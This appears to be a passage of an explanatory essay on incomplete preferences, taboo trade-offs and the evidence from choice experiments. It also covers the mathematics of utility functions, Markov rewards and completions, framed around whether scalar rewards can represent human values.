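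Chang is right that ranking requires much less than Anderson supposes. But a scalar reward function does more than rank options. It puts everything in one unit, and the agent maximises the total. Anderson's objection to weighing mothers and friends on a common scale therefore still applies to a machine that adds up rewards, even though it does not show that people's preferences have gaps.

### Refusing every price while ranking every pair

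A person may refuse every offer for something because she ranks it first, which is different from having a gap in her preferences. James Griffin says that one value "trumps" another if any amount of the first, however small, is worth more than any amount of the second, however large. In a weaker version, which he calls discontinuity, enough of the first outranks any amount of the second. In both cases, it is clear which option ranks higher. The traveller who compares times only when the fares are equal gives fare strict priority over time. Her ranking is complete, although numerical scores cannot represent some rankings with strict priorities.

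Sweetening, or slightly improving an offer, cannot easily distinguish a strict priority from a gap, where a person prefers neither option. A woman who refuses a million dollars to end a friendship may also refuse a million and ten dollars in either case. Asking what she would give up to keep the friend is more informative. If friendship has strict priority over money, she prefers the friend to every sum and would pay any amount, whereas if she has a gap, there are sums at which she prefers neither.

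Chang doubts that one whole kind of good outranks another. She gives the example of a stiff but friendly acquaintance with the local butcher, which counts as a friendship but is surely not worth more than a million dollars. She instead compares particular goods, and calls one "emphatically better" than another if it is better and would remain so however much the other improved within its own kind. A close friendship may be emphatically better than a million dollars even though the acquaintance with the butcher is worth less. Someone who thinks this will give up the acquaintance for a million dollars but refuse any sum for the close friendship, and their ranking may still be complete.

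### Experiments on taboo trade-offs

Psychologists have studied the indignation that Raz describes. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, which rules out trade-offs with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against something like money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as in a choice between the lives of two children.

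In Tetlock and colleagues' first experiment, 127 undergraduates from campus political groups judged five routine purchases, including food and a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, including votes, body organs and adoption rights. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones. Libertarians hardly objected to anything and Marxists disliked even some routine purchases, but there were only 12 libertarians and 14 Marxists. Mainstream liberals and conservatives were more willing to volunteer to oppose a proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights if they had just read the list of taboo purchases. The researchers suggest that thinking about such trades made participants feel tainted, but concede that the list may just have made the threat of legalisation seem more real.

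In the second experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo version, he can pay $1 million for a liver transplant that will save Johnny, aged five, or spend the money on other needs, such as equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he has one liver and must give it to either Johnny or another boy. Participants also learned whether Robert decided quickly or agonised over the choice. The table shows their average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

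| Robert's decision | Quick and easy | Long and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

These results fit poorly with the idea that a taboo trade-off involves a gap. Participants firmly believed that Robert should save Johnny in the taboo version. They were angrier when he took a long time to decide this, perhaps because they took his hesitation as a sign that he valued the million dollars too highly. In the tragic version, they reacted almost equally to either outcome and thought better of Robert for agonising, so if they had a gap anywhere, it was between the two boys.

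Later studies have extended this work more than they have repeated it. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner ran two experiments on taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs. The difficulty of a decision and the negative emotion it aroused followed different patterns. They had predicted this because people who treat a value as inviolable can refuse a trade easily, even when it upsets them. Raz's young musician, by contrast, finds it hard to choose between law and the clarinet.

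### Objecting to the trade or to the offer

Adding money to an offer can make people like it less. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study in which participants judged a deal over Iran's nuclear programme. In every version, the United States would reduce its aid to Israel, and for half of the participants the deal also paid Iran $40 billion. Those who held the programme sacred expressed less support and more anger when the deal included the money. A score that added the value of the $40 billion to the value of the rest of the deal would predict the opposite. Tests that use sweetening to find gaps in a person's preferences have the same problem, because they assume that the person regards the extra money as an improvement.

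Some objections weaken when the trade is described differently. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. Earlier work by Tetlock found that opposition to organ sales softened among people who became convinced that sales would save lives, that the poor would get help to buy organs, and that desperation would not force them to sell. In that case the trade itself also changed, since a market with those protections is better than one without them.

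Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, measured how far such opposition depends on the benefits. They asked 2,666 US residents to choose between the current system, which bans payments to kidney donors, and one that paid donors $30,000 or $100,000. Each person chose five times, with different assumed increases in transplants. About 46% favoured payment whatever the increase, 21% always opposed it, and 18% switched to favouring it once the increase was large enough. Support was about 15 percentage points lower if the patient paid than if a public agency did, mainly because respondents worried about who would get the kidneys. The size of the payment did not affect support.

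The steadfast opponents meant what they said. When respondents could gain money by letting the researchers donate to a foundation that supports paying donors, 21.4% of these opponents agreed, compared with 42.9% of everyone else. Even so, their answers do not establish a gap. Elias and colleagues model support for a new system as

U = Π + ρQ

where Q is the number of extra transplants, ρ is the weight a person gives to each, and Π is her reaction to the system's other features. She supports the system if U is positive. To take invented numbers, if ρ is 1 and Π is −20, she switches when the gain passes 20. If Π is −200 and the gain cannot exceed 100, she never switches, yet her ranking is complete and even has an exchange rate.

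She may instead be following a rule. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, argue from brain scans that people do not represent sacred values as costs and benefits. The evidence from later scans is narrow. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cautions that two of the most direct studies used participants chosen for their extreme ideological views. Even if she is following a rule, it need not leave a gap in her preferences, because someone who believes that nobody should ever sell a kidney can rank every sale below every refusal to sell.

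People also accept indirectly some trades that they reject when the trades are stated openly. Most would not take cash to let a stranger die, but they would limit how much they spent to rescue a sailor from a sunken submarine. Many who would refuse a lump sum to breathe carcinogens accept a higher wage for a job that exposes them. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) argues that such "shadow pricing" is inevitable when stakes are high, because nobody can spend without limit on every sacred cause. Public bodies that put an explicit price on risks to life face objections that people do not raise against these hidden prices. But calculating a price from someone's choices does not show that she holds any view about the rate, and her choices about wages and rescues may imply quite different rates.

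Outrage is therefore weak evidence that people cannot rank two options, and much better evidence that they are unwilling to put them on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that unwillingness is enough to make a scalar reward unsuitable. A woman who ranks her friend above any sum of money may have complete preferences and still object to a system that assigns the friend a dollar value.

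## Experiments on whether people's preferences are complete

Outrage at a trade does not show whether a person can rank the options, so economists have looked for incomplete preferences in calmer settings, mostly choices between small gambles. An ordinary choice experiment cannot detect them. The economist Danan explained in *Dissertation Abstract* (2005) that someone who cannot rank the options still has to take one, and a person with complete preferences could have made the same choice.

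Experimenters therefore let people put off the choice, leave it to a coin toss, or say that they do not know. But people may choose these options for reasons other than incomplete preferences. They may be indifferent, expect their tastes to change, like randomness, or want to avoid the effort of deciding. Experimenters can rule out indifference by offering a small bonus for choosing at once, which an indifferent person would take.

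### Paying to put off a choice

Danan assumed that a person's preferences between two options are incomplete if and only if she would rather postpone the choice than commit to either option now. He and Anthony Ziegelmeyer recruited people for two sessions and offered them a choice between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. They could commit in the first session or wait for the second. Some waited even when committing in the first session would have earned them a little extra.

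In *Are preferences incomplete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2004) found incomplete preferences in two thirds of the participants whose choices fitted the theory. Incompleteness averaged about 17% on their scale and did not depend significantly on how risky the lottery was. Their later version, *Are preferences complete?* (2006), again concludes that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

The bonus rules out indifference, but the result still depends on Danan's assumption. A person might clearly prefer the lottery today and still pay to wait because she may feel differently next week. Economists call this a preference for flexibility and usually attribute it to uncertainty about one's future tastes.

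In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) reported two experiments with real goods at the University of St Andrews. They showed people all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets from a set of five. The headsets had similar prices but different strengths. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, one menu was drawn at random for each person, who then made a final choice from it. One person in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred at that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second.

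In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022), 35% of the people who could defer a choice did so. People who could defer generally chose more consistently than those who could not. For most of those who deferred, a model that allows gaps in the ranking explained their behaviour better than a complete ranking did. In that model, a person picks an option only if she prefers it to everything else on the menu. Those who deferred also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness.

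In the first experiment, people could try on the headsets before their final choice, so some may have deferred to get more information. The second experiment removed this reason, but people could still defer to avoid effort. Those who deferred had to think about a menu again only if the draw selected it, and they paid 50p only if they then won a headset. Each deferral therefore cost about half a penny on average (50p × 1/26 × 1/4). That would make a careful person who was indifferent between the options choose at once, but would hardly stop a tired person from deferring. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

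### Letting a coin decide

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, asked 55 people, mostly business and economics students at Maastricht University, to choose between two urns of 100 red and black balls. Drawing a ball of the winning colour earned €15. Over 21 decisions, the number of winning balls in Urn A fell from 100 to 0 in steps of five. The mix in Urn B was unknown and stayed the same. Participants could choose either urn or leave the choice to a device that worked like a fair coin toss.

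Someone who puts the chance of winning from Urn B at exactly 40% is indifferent only when Urn A has 40 winning balls, so she should choose the coin toss at most once. If she can say only that the chance lies between 33% and 47%, she cannot rank the urns when Urn A has 35, 40 or 45 winning balls, and may choose the toss all three times.

Cettolin and Riedl left out 20 people who had made plainly inferior choices at the two ends of the list. Of the other 35, 48% chose the toss at least twice, usually in consecutive decisions. To check whether carelessness or rough indifference explained this, they repeated the experiment with new participants, replacing Urn B with a sure €7.50. This time, 90% chose the toss at most once. In a third experiment, they raised the prize for Urn B to €20. People then chose the toss when Urn A had more winning balls, as the theory of gaps predicts.

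A liking for randomness is harder to rule out, because the toss also narrows the range of possible chances of winning. If the chance of winning from Urn B is between 33% and 47% and the chance from Urn A is 40%, a toss between them gives a chance between 36.5% and 43.5%. Someone with complete preferences might want that narrower range. A further experiment in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) separates the two explanations. Among people who showed the original pattern, about half behaved as if they had gaps in their preferences and about a third as if they liked to randomise. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. Since about half of all participants showed the pattern, only about a quarter of all participants gave clear evidence of a gap.

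These gaps also differ from the gap between law and the clarinet because they come from ignorance about what is in an urn, which anyone could resolve by counting the balls.

### Asking people whether they know

Nielsen and Rigotti let people say directly that they had no ranking. In their main sample, 639 Americans recruited online compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same" or answer "I don't know". An algorithm used their answers to predict what they would prefer in a new question, and their payment depended on that prediction. The algorithm ignored every "I don't know", so people had a reason to give that answer when a guess might make the prediction less accurate.

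In this sample, 39% of people said "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons. The person who gave this answer most often did so in 17 of 50 questions.

Indifference does not seem to explain these answers. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked people to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two equally and under 1% said they did not know. People also tended to report indifference between similar gambles and gaps between dissimilar ones. Uncertainty about how likely a verb was was not the main cause either. Among people who were sure of the likelihood, 36% reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave new participants the exact odds, 37% still reported a gap. They conclude that most of the gaps come from people's imprecise attitudes to risk.

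This seems to conflict with Cettolin and Riedl's result that repeated coin tosses almost disappeared when participants knew the odds. The difference may be partly because their participants compared a single sure sum with prospects that differed only in the chance of winning, whereas Nielsen and Rigotti asked more questions and used gambles that differed in two payments at once.

Nielsen and Rigotti also tested 200 people on harder comparisons, in which symbols (written here as x or y) replaced some of the payments. The same symbol always stood for the same unknown amount.

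| Gambles (payment if not a verb, payment if a verb) | Strict preference | Indifferent | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ($14, x) or ($14, x) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| ($14, x) or ($8, x) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| ($14, x) or ($14, y) | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| First pair with long sums | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Second pair with long sums | 39% | 11% | 51% |

In this version, 76% of people reported at least one gap. Nielsen and Rigotti take the increase as a sign that gaps are more common in complex choices. But the participants lacked information about the payments and had to work through tedious arithmetic, so the 76% is weak evidence of how often people with all the facts would be unable to rank two options.

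### Inconsistency and hidden gaps

People may also have gaps in their preferences that they do not notice. Nielsen and Rigotti had all participants answer the same questions again, without the options of indifference or "I don't know". In 14% of the cases where participants had stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble. If these reversals count as hidden gaps, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences.

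That figure is much too high to take at face value. Each person stated about 44 strict preferences, so someone who made random slips 14% of the time would almost certainly reverse at least one. Slips were common, since people failed to prefer a gamble 11% of the time even when it paid more whatever the word was.

People reversed their choices most often on the questions where others said "I don't know" (the correlation was about 0.8), which is better evidence for hidden gaps in their preferences. But this could also happen if some gambles are nearly equal in value, since people would then both hesitate and make mistakes more often.

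Forcing people to choose made them less consistent. Their rankings were circular, which violates transitivity, in 4.0% of forced choices. When people could instead report indifference or a gap in their preferences, the rate was 1.7% counting only strict preferences and 3.3% counting reported indifference as well. Much of the improvement therefore came from letting people report ties, which a complete ranking also allows.

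Other experiments distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences by letting people choose several items. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes a design in which someone who is indifferent between everything on a menu can safely choose all of it, while someone who maximises utility and is not indifferent has a reason not to. Bouacida, who also recorded every item that people were willing to choose, found widespread indifference, and allowing for incomplete preferences did not explain any more of his participants' choices. Complete preferences explained 96% of the choices if the menu could affect how people applied them, though such a flexible model can fit many different patterns of choice.

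Recent work has not settled whether people's preferences are complete. People often choose differently when they face the same risky choice again, and Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that researchers often take this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. But someone who is indifferent between the options could also vary her choices. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports violations of both completeness and transitivity in the same data on choice under uncertainty. Most theories give up only one of these assumptions. If people violate both, a theory that drops only completeness will not be enough to describe their preferences.

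### Comparing whole lives

Small gambles are very different from the choices that philosophers have in mind. Burone and Decancq's *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (2026) comes closer to those choices by surveying 2,050 Dutch adults about income, health and social relations.

Each person compared her own life with one that had perfect health and social relations but a lower income. Someone with €1,600 a month first considered the alternative at €800. If she preferred it, the next offer was €400, and if she preferred her own life, it was €1,200. Economists use the term "equivalent income" for the income at which the alternative would be as good as her own life. Ten of these questions narrowed it to a range of about €2. If she answered "Don't know", the questions stopped and the range stayed wide.

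At some point, 26% of people gave this answer. Exact indifference is an unlikely explanation, since 18% had given the answer by the fourth question, when the offers were still more than €100 apart for someone on an average income. People took longer over the questions they answered this way, which suggests they weren't just trying to finish early. Those who found the questions unclear gave the answer more often, so confusion probably explains some of it. People in worse health, for whom perfect health was harder to imagine, also gave it more often. Burone and Decancq do not claim to know whether the cause is an unfamiliar question, an unfinished judgement or values that cannot be ranked.

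These gaps matter if an official wants one number for each person's well-being. Suppose the person with €1,600 answers "Don't know" to the first question. Her equivalent income could then be anything from €0 to €1,600. Burone and Decancq ranked people by the low end of their range and then by the high end, and found that fewer than half of the bottom tenth in the first ranking were also in the bottom tenth in the second. Using the low end, 65% of the bottom tenth had answered "Don't know", and their average income was about €1,600 a month. Using the high end, it was under €1,100. The choice between the two ends therefore determines whether help goes to people with wide ranges or people with low incomes.

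### The dispute over a common currency

Psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about whether people value all options on a common scale before they choose. If they do, someone who hesitates may just be slow to work out a value that already exists, and we could try to record that value as a score.

The best-known evidence for a common currency comes from recordings of brain activity. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported on monkeys choosing between different amounts of different juices. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, fired according to how much the monkey valued a juice, whichever juice it was. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed human brain scans in 2012 and argued that activity in a nearby region tracks the value of rewards as different as food and money.

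The psychologists Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown argued in 2023 that people have no common currency, or universal scale, for value. In their view, people can compare options only with respect to some more specific value, which depends on their goals and current state. They favour models in which people use simple rules or ranks, where a person might judge a salary by its rank among the salaries she can remember. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv had questioned the neuroscience in 2021. They argued that brain activity can rise and fall with value without representing it, and that animals may learn what to do without calculating a value first.

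Behavioural experiments give Walasek and Brown some support. If people had one fixed exchange rate between attributes, they should rank options the same way however they are asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment in which 48% of 104 people picked one of two options when they chose directly. Only 12% of another 170 favoured it in a matching task, where people typically state how much of one attribute would make the two options equal. The two groups clearly did not apply the same rate, though each person may have settled on one for the task.

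The recordings do not show that preferences are complete. A monkey that has to choose between two juices may value them on the spot, and a person whose preferences have a gap might do the same when an experimenter makes her choose. Walasek and Brown's view is also compatible with people using a temporary scale for one purpose, as the traveller does when she prices her time.

### How common gaps are

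Estimates of how many people have incomplete preferences depend heavily on the method. Nielsen and Rigotti's review of earlier work includes experiments from the 1980s in which about 10% of people were undecided, although answering "I do not know" let the experimenter choose for them. In a 2015 study, 87% of participants said at least once that they were unsure, but they had no financial reason to report this accurately. When people could randomise between options, between 50% and 75% did so in a way that might indicate incomplete preferences, though some probably just liked to randomise.

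People who answer more questions have more chances to report a gap, so the share of comparisons with a gap is more useful to a designer than the share of people who report one. For simple gambles over a few dollars, the share of comparisons is about 3%, and Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices capture people's tastes fairly well in such cases. Gaps seem to be more common when the options are very different or when people weigh income against health and relationships. None of these experiments asked anyone to choose between two careers, so the 3% figure should not be applied to choices like Raz's.

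## What a number can record about an incomplete ranking

No score can exactly reproduce incomplete preferences, but a score can still preserve much of the information in them. Mathematicians and economists have worked out how much, and it is more than the definition of completeness suggests.

### Complete rankings that have no score

The rule that every complete and transitive ranking has a utility function holds for finite lists of options, but it can fail when the options vary continuously. Take the traveller who always chooses the cheaper journey and considers travel time only when the fares are equal, and suppose that fares can take any value, including fractions of a cent. Her ranking is called lexicographic, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. She can rank every pair of journeys, yet no utility function u represents her ranking:

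1. At each fare, she prefers a 30-minute journey to a 45-minute one, so u must give the faster journey a higher number. That leaves an interval between the two numbers.
2. She prefers every journey at a lower fare to every journey at a higher one, so the intervals for different fares cannot overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction of two whole numbers, so each fare would have a fraction of its own.
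4. There are not enough fractions. Mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in one numbered list, but no such list could hold every possible fare between $10 and $20.

Completeness is therefore necessary for a utility function but not sufficient. The missing condition is continuity, which roughly means that a strict preference does not change if the options change by a small enough amount. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of bundles of goods has a utility function. The traveller's ranking is not continuous, because she prefers 30 minutes for $10 to 45 minutes for $10, but raising the first fare by any amount, however small, reverses her preference.

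Real fares come in whole cents, which removes the difficulty. If no journey takes more than 600 minutes, a penalty of 601 points for each cent of fare and one point for each minute puts all journeys in her order. So a strict priority is more of a problem for the theory than for a designer. But the 601 depends on the length of the longest journey, and it could rank some journeys wrongly if someone added one that takes two days.

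### What an expected score requires

An agent that maximises an average needs a score that ranks gambles as well as outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found the conditions for this. Let A, B and C be gambles, and let pA + (1 − p)C be the gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. There are four conditions, or axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to gambles. The other two are:

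- **Independence:** A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every p between 0 and 1 (excluding both ends).
- **Continuity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is some p at which the person is indifferent between pA + (1 − p)C and B.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function ranks gambles by their expected utility exactly as the person does.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with fruit. Suppose a coin toss gives someone a piece of fruit on heads and chocolate on tails. If they prefer an apple to a banana, they should also prefer the toss with the apple to the same toss with the banana, however the coin is weighted. The continuity axiom guarantees the break-even chance that placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 and obtained utilities with several dimensions instead of one.

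A utility of 4.3 means nothing by itself, because a utility function's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that utilities and rewards have meaning only through the preferences they represent. If they are right, then when a ranking leaves two options uncompared, the order of the numbers assigned to them doesn't represent any preference.

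### What adding up rewards requires

Anyone who has a utility function for whole sequences of events can turn it into rewards by defining each step's reward as the resulting change in utility. This requires no further axioms, but a step's reward may then depend on everything that happened before it, which is usually too much for an agent to remember. Designers therefore prefer a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's most recent experience.

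Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have a Markov reward if and only if they satisfy the four axioms above and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. They have also written the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The utility function then has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is a step t followed by a history h, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 on whatever follows.

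The fifth axiom is easiest to understand when γ is 1. Suppose the step is a half-hour wait, and consider two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | wait, then a holiday | a day at work |
| Second toss | wait, then a day at work | a holiday |

Both tosses give the same chances of a wait, a holiday and a day at work. They differ only in whether the wait comes before the holiday or before work. The axiom holds if the person is indifferent between them. Someone who finds waiting for a holiday pleasant and waiting for work miserable would prefer the first toss, so no Markov reward without discounting fits her preferences.

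In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways for a designer to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation), a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of sequences of events. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

In a version of one of their examples, a tourist wants to take the coast road in one direction and the inland road in the other, and does not mind which comes first. Let c₁ and i₁ be the rewards for the coast and inland roads on the way out, and c₂ and i₂ the rewards on the way back. To represent her preference, c₁ + i₂ and i₁ + c₂ must each be larger than both c₁ + c₂ and i₁ + i₂. But the first two totals have the same sum as the last two, c₁ + i₁ + c₂ + i₂, so no choice of rewards can satisfy this.

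The tourist's preferences are complete, and a score for the whole trip could express them, with a score of 1 for the mixed trips and 0 for the others. The problem comes from rewarding each leg separately. A designer can solve it by including the outward road in the description of the return leg.

### Using a set of utility functions

Without completeness, preferences need a different kind of representation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested in 1944 that utility would then become a many-dimensional vector, but they did not develop the idea. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms and built the first systematic theory without it. He looked for a single function that agreed with whatever preferences a person had.

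Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, used a set of functions instead. If preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that

p ≽ q exactly when E_p(u) − E_q(u) ≥ 0, whichever u we take from U

where E_p(u) is the expected utility of lottery p according to u. Their theorem covers any finite list of prizes and many infinite ones. When every function gives two lotteries the same expected utility, the person is indifferent. When some functions favour p and others favour q, she has a gap.

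If we leave out gambles, the requirements for representing an incomplete ranking with a set of utility functions are "surprisingly weak", as Evren and Ok (2011) put it in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*. Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015), in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*, cite Evren and Ok's result that any ranking, with or without gaps, can be represented this way if it is transitive and each option is at least as preferable as itself.

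A short proof of the result defines a function for each option X that gives 1 to every option the person finds at least as preferable as X, and 0 to the rest. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A gets a 1 wherever B does, so no function scores A below B. If A is not at least as preferable as B, the function for B gives B a 1 and A a 0. A set of functions like this exists even for the lexicographic ranking.

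The proof achieves this generality with functions that only rewrite a person's comparisons as ones and zeros, so a designer learns nothing new from them. Sets become useful when a few functions summarise many comparisons and each has a clear meaning, such as a rate of exchange between time and money.

Sets also succeed with the four careers for which ranges of numbers failed. Two functions are enough:

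| Career | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Clarinet | 10 | 0 |
| Clarinet with raise | 11 | 1 |
| Law | 0 | 10 |
| Law with raise | 1 | 11 |

Each raise is an improvement under both functions, but every comparison of a clarinet career with a legal one comes out differently under the two. The clarinet career's range (0 to 10) overlaps with that of the better-paid clarinet career (1 to 11), but this does not matter because we compare the options one function at a time. The table does not show why there is no preference, since the same functions fit someone who thinks the careers are on a par, someone who thinks they are incomparable and someone whose ranking is vague.

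Gaps can also come from beliefs. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, represents preferences with sets that combine probabilities and utilities. In Cettolin and Riedl's experiment, people knew what €15 was worth to them but could not put an exact probability on drawing a winning ball. The traveller, by contrast, knows exactly how long each journey takes but may not know what her time is worth. Nau adds that a set can describe several people who disagree, or an observer's partial information about one person's preferences. If a designer uses a set because she has not yet asked the traveller enough questions, the set should shrink as she learns more.

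### The journeys at a range of rates

Suppose now that the traveller choosing between journey A ($20 and 30 minutes) and journey B ($10 and 45 minutes) accepts a range of rates for her time rather than one exact rate. She prefers one journey to another if its full cost is lower at some rate in the range and higher at none.

| Value of an hour | Full cost of A | Full cost of B | Full cost of B with $1 off |
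|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $27.50 | $21.25 | $20.25 |
| $30 | $35.00 | $32.50 | $31.50 |
| $40 | $40.00 | $40.00 | $39.00 |
| $44 | $42.00 | $43.00 | $42.00 |
| $50 | $45.00 | $47.50 | $46.50 |

If her range runs from $15 to $30 an hour, B is always cheaper, so she prefers B even though she has no exact rate. Checking the two ends of the range is enough, because full cost rises in a straight line with the value of an hour, so a journey that is cheaper at both ends is cheaper throughout.

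If her range runs from $30 to $50, B is cheaper at the lower end and A at the upper end, so she has a gap. Taking a dollar off B moves the tie from $40 to $44, which is still inside the range, so the gap remains. A designer who fixed her rate at $40 would score the journeys as equal before the discount and rank B first after it.

The calculation also measures the gap in the traveller's ranking. B becomes preferable once its discount reaches $2.50, because its full cost at $50 an hour then equals A's. A $2.50 discount on A would likewise make A preferable. A smaller discount on either journey leaves her with no preference between them. She still ranks journey C last, because it is more expensive and slower than both.

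At a discount of $2.50 she prefers B, but at $2.49 she has no preference, so an arbitrarily small change can remove a strict preference. *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020) discusses a theorem that David Schmeidler published in 1971 about options that vary continuously. If weak preferences hold in the limit, strict preferences survive small changes, and the person strictly prefers at least one option to another, then her preferences must be complete. If she has a strict preference but her preferences are incomplete, at least one of the first two conditions must therefore fail.

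The theorem is at best a weak argument for completeness. Its two continuity conditions look harmless separately, but together they rule out any gaps in the ranking, and it is not unreasonable for the traveller to have a range of rates with an edge. It is more plausible that her range has no sharp edge than that the theorem gives her a reason to adopt a single rate.

### Filling the gaps

A completion is a full ranking that keeps every strict preference in an incomplete ranking and fills its gaps. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) traces the study of completions back to Edward Szpilrajn, who proved in 1930 that every partial ordering can be extended to a full one. Suppose that f is a score for a completion, so that f(Y) > f(X) whenever the person prefers Y to X. Then maximising f never selects a dominated option:

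1. Let X be the available option with the highest score.
2. If the person preferred some available option Y to X, then f(Y) would be higher than f(X), so X would not have the highest score.

The best formal defence of scalar rewards is that a designer who uses the right kind of score will never give a person an option when she would have preferred another one on offer. This holds however many gaps there are in her preferences, and it does not require her values to have a common unit.

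Such scores usually exist. Alcantud and colleagues show that one always exists if the options can be put in a numbered list. Dubra and colleagues prove that one exists for the preferences over lotteries that their theorem covers, and build it by adding functions from the set. The traveller's case is simpler, since averaging the full costs at $30 and $50 an hour gives the full cost at $40.

The requirement that f keep every strict preference is demanding. Suppose the traveller's range is still $30 to $50 an hour, and a taxi can make the trip in 15 minutes for $34. At $50 an hour, the taxi's full cost is $46.50, against $45 for A, and the gap is wider at lower rates, so she prefers A. A designer who guessed that her time was worth $60 an hour would put the taxi at $49 and A at $50, and send her by taxi.

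Even a rate at the edge of the range can turn a strict preference into a tie. If A is $2.50 cheaper than usual, it ties with B at $30 an hour and beats B at every higher rate, so the traveller prefers A. A designer who used $30 would see a tie and might pick B. Evren (2012) notes more generally, in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, that a set like Dubra and colleagues' may contain functions that do this. Any rate strictly between $30 and $50 avoids the problem.

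Abel, Dabney and colleagues use much the same idea when they ask whether a reward expresses a partial ordering. The reward must match the comparisons in the ordering but can rank the remaining pairs in any way. They describe the designer as indifferent about those pairs. A reward can therefore express a partial ordering, in their sense, without recording which pairs the ordering leaves unranked.

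The defence omits the fact that a completion contains preferences the person does not have. With a dollar off B, a score at $40 an hour puts B ahead of A by exactly a dollar, but the traveller with a range of $30 to $50 prefers neither. Another traveller whose time is worth exactly $40 has the same score and does prefer B. If B is full and both have to take A, only the second traveller has lost something by her own standards. The score does not record this difference. Dubra and colleagues regard this as a major disadvantage of using a single function, because the original preferences cannot be recovered from it.

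A completion also hides how much the designer has decided. At the original fares, a rate of $35 an hour selects B and a rate of $45 selects A. Both rates lie within the traveller's range and neither ever selects a dominated journey, so the proof gives no reason to choose between them. A booking company that earned more from more expensive tickets could use $45 for every customer like her and still truthfully claim that it never gave anyone a journey when they preferred another.

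### When values can simply be added

The full cost of a journey is the sum of an amount for the fare and an amount for the time. Adding values in this way requires more than a complete ranking, and the usual further condition is mutual preferential independence. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if the person ranks combinations within the group the same way whatever levels the others are fixed at. The attributes are mutually preferentially independent if this is true of every group.

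Debreu proved that when at least three attributes matter to a person, a complete and continuous ranking that meets this condition has a utility function of the form

u = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n)

where x₁ to x_n are the levels of the attributes and each f converts one attribute into utility. With only two attributes, the condition is too easy to satisfy, and the theorem needs a further assumption about how the person trades them off.

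The condition can fail when the value of saving time depends on comfort. Suppose a train passenger would pay up to $12 to save 15 minutes if she had to stand, but only $6 if she had a seat. A is 15 minutes faster than B and costs $10 more, so she prefers A if she would have to stand on both and B if she would have a seat on both. Because her ranking of fares and times depends on whether she has a seat, no sum of separate scores for fare, time and seating can match it. The designer could fix the score by counting standing minutes and seated minutes as separate attributes.

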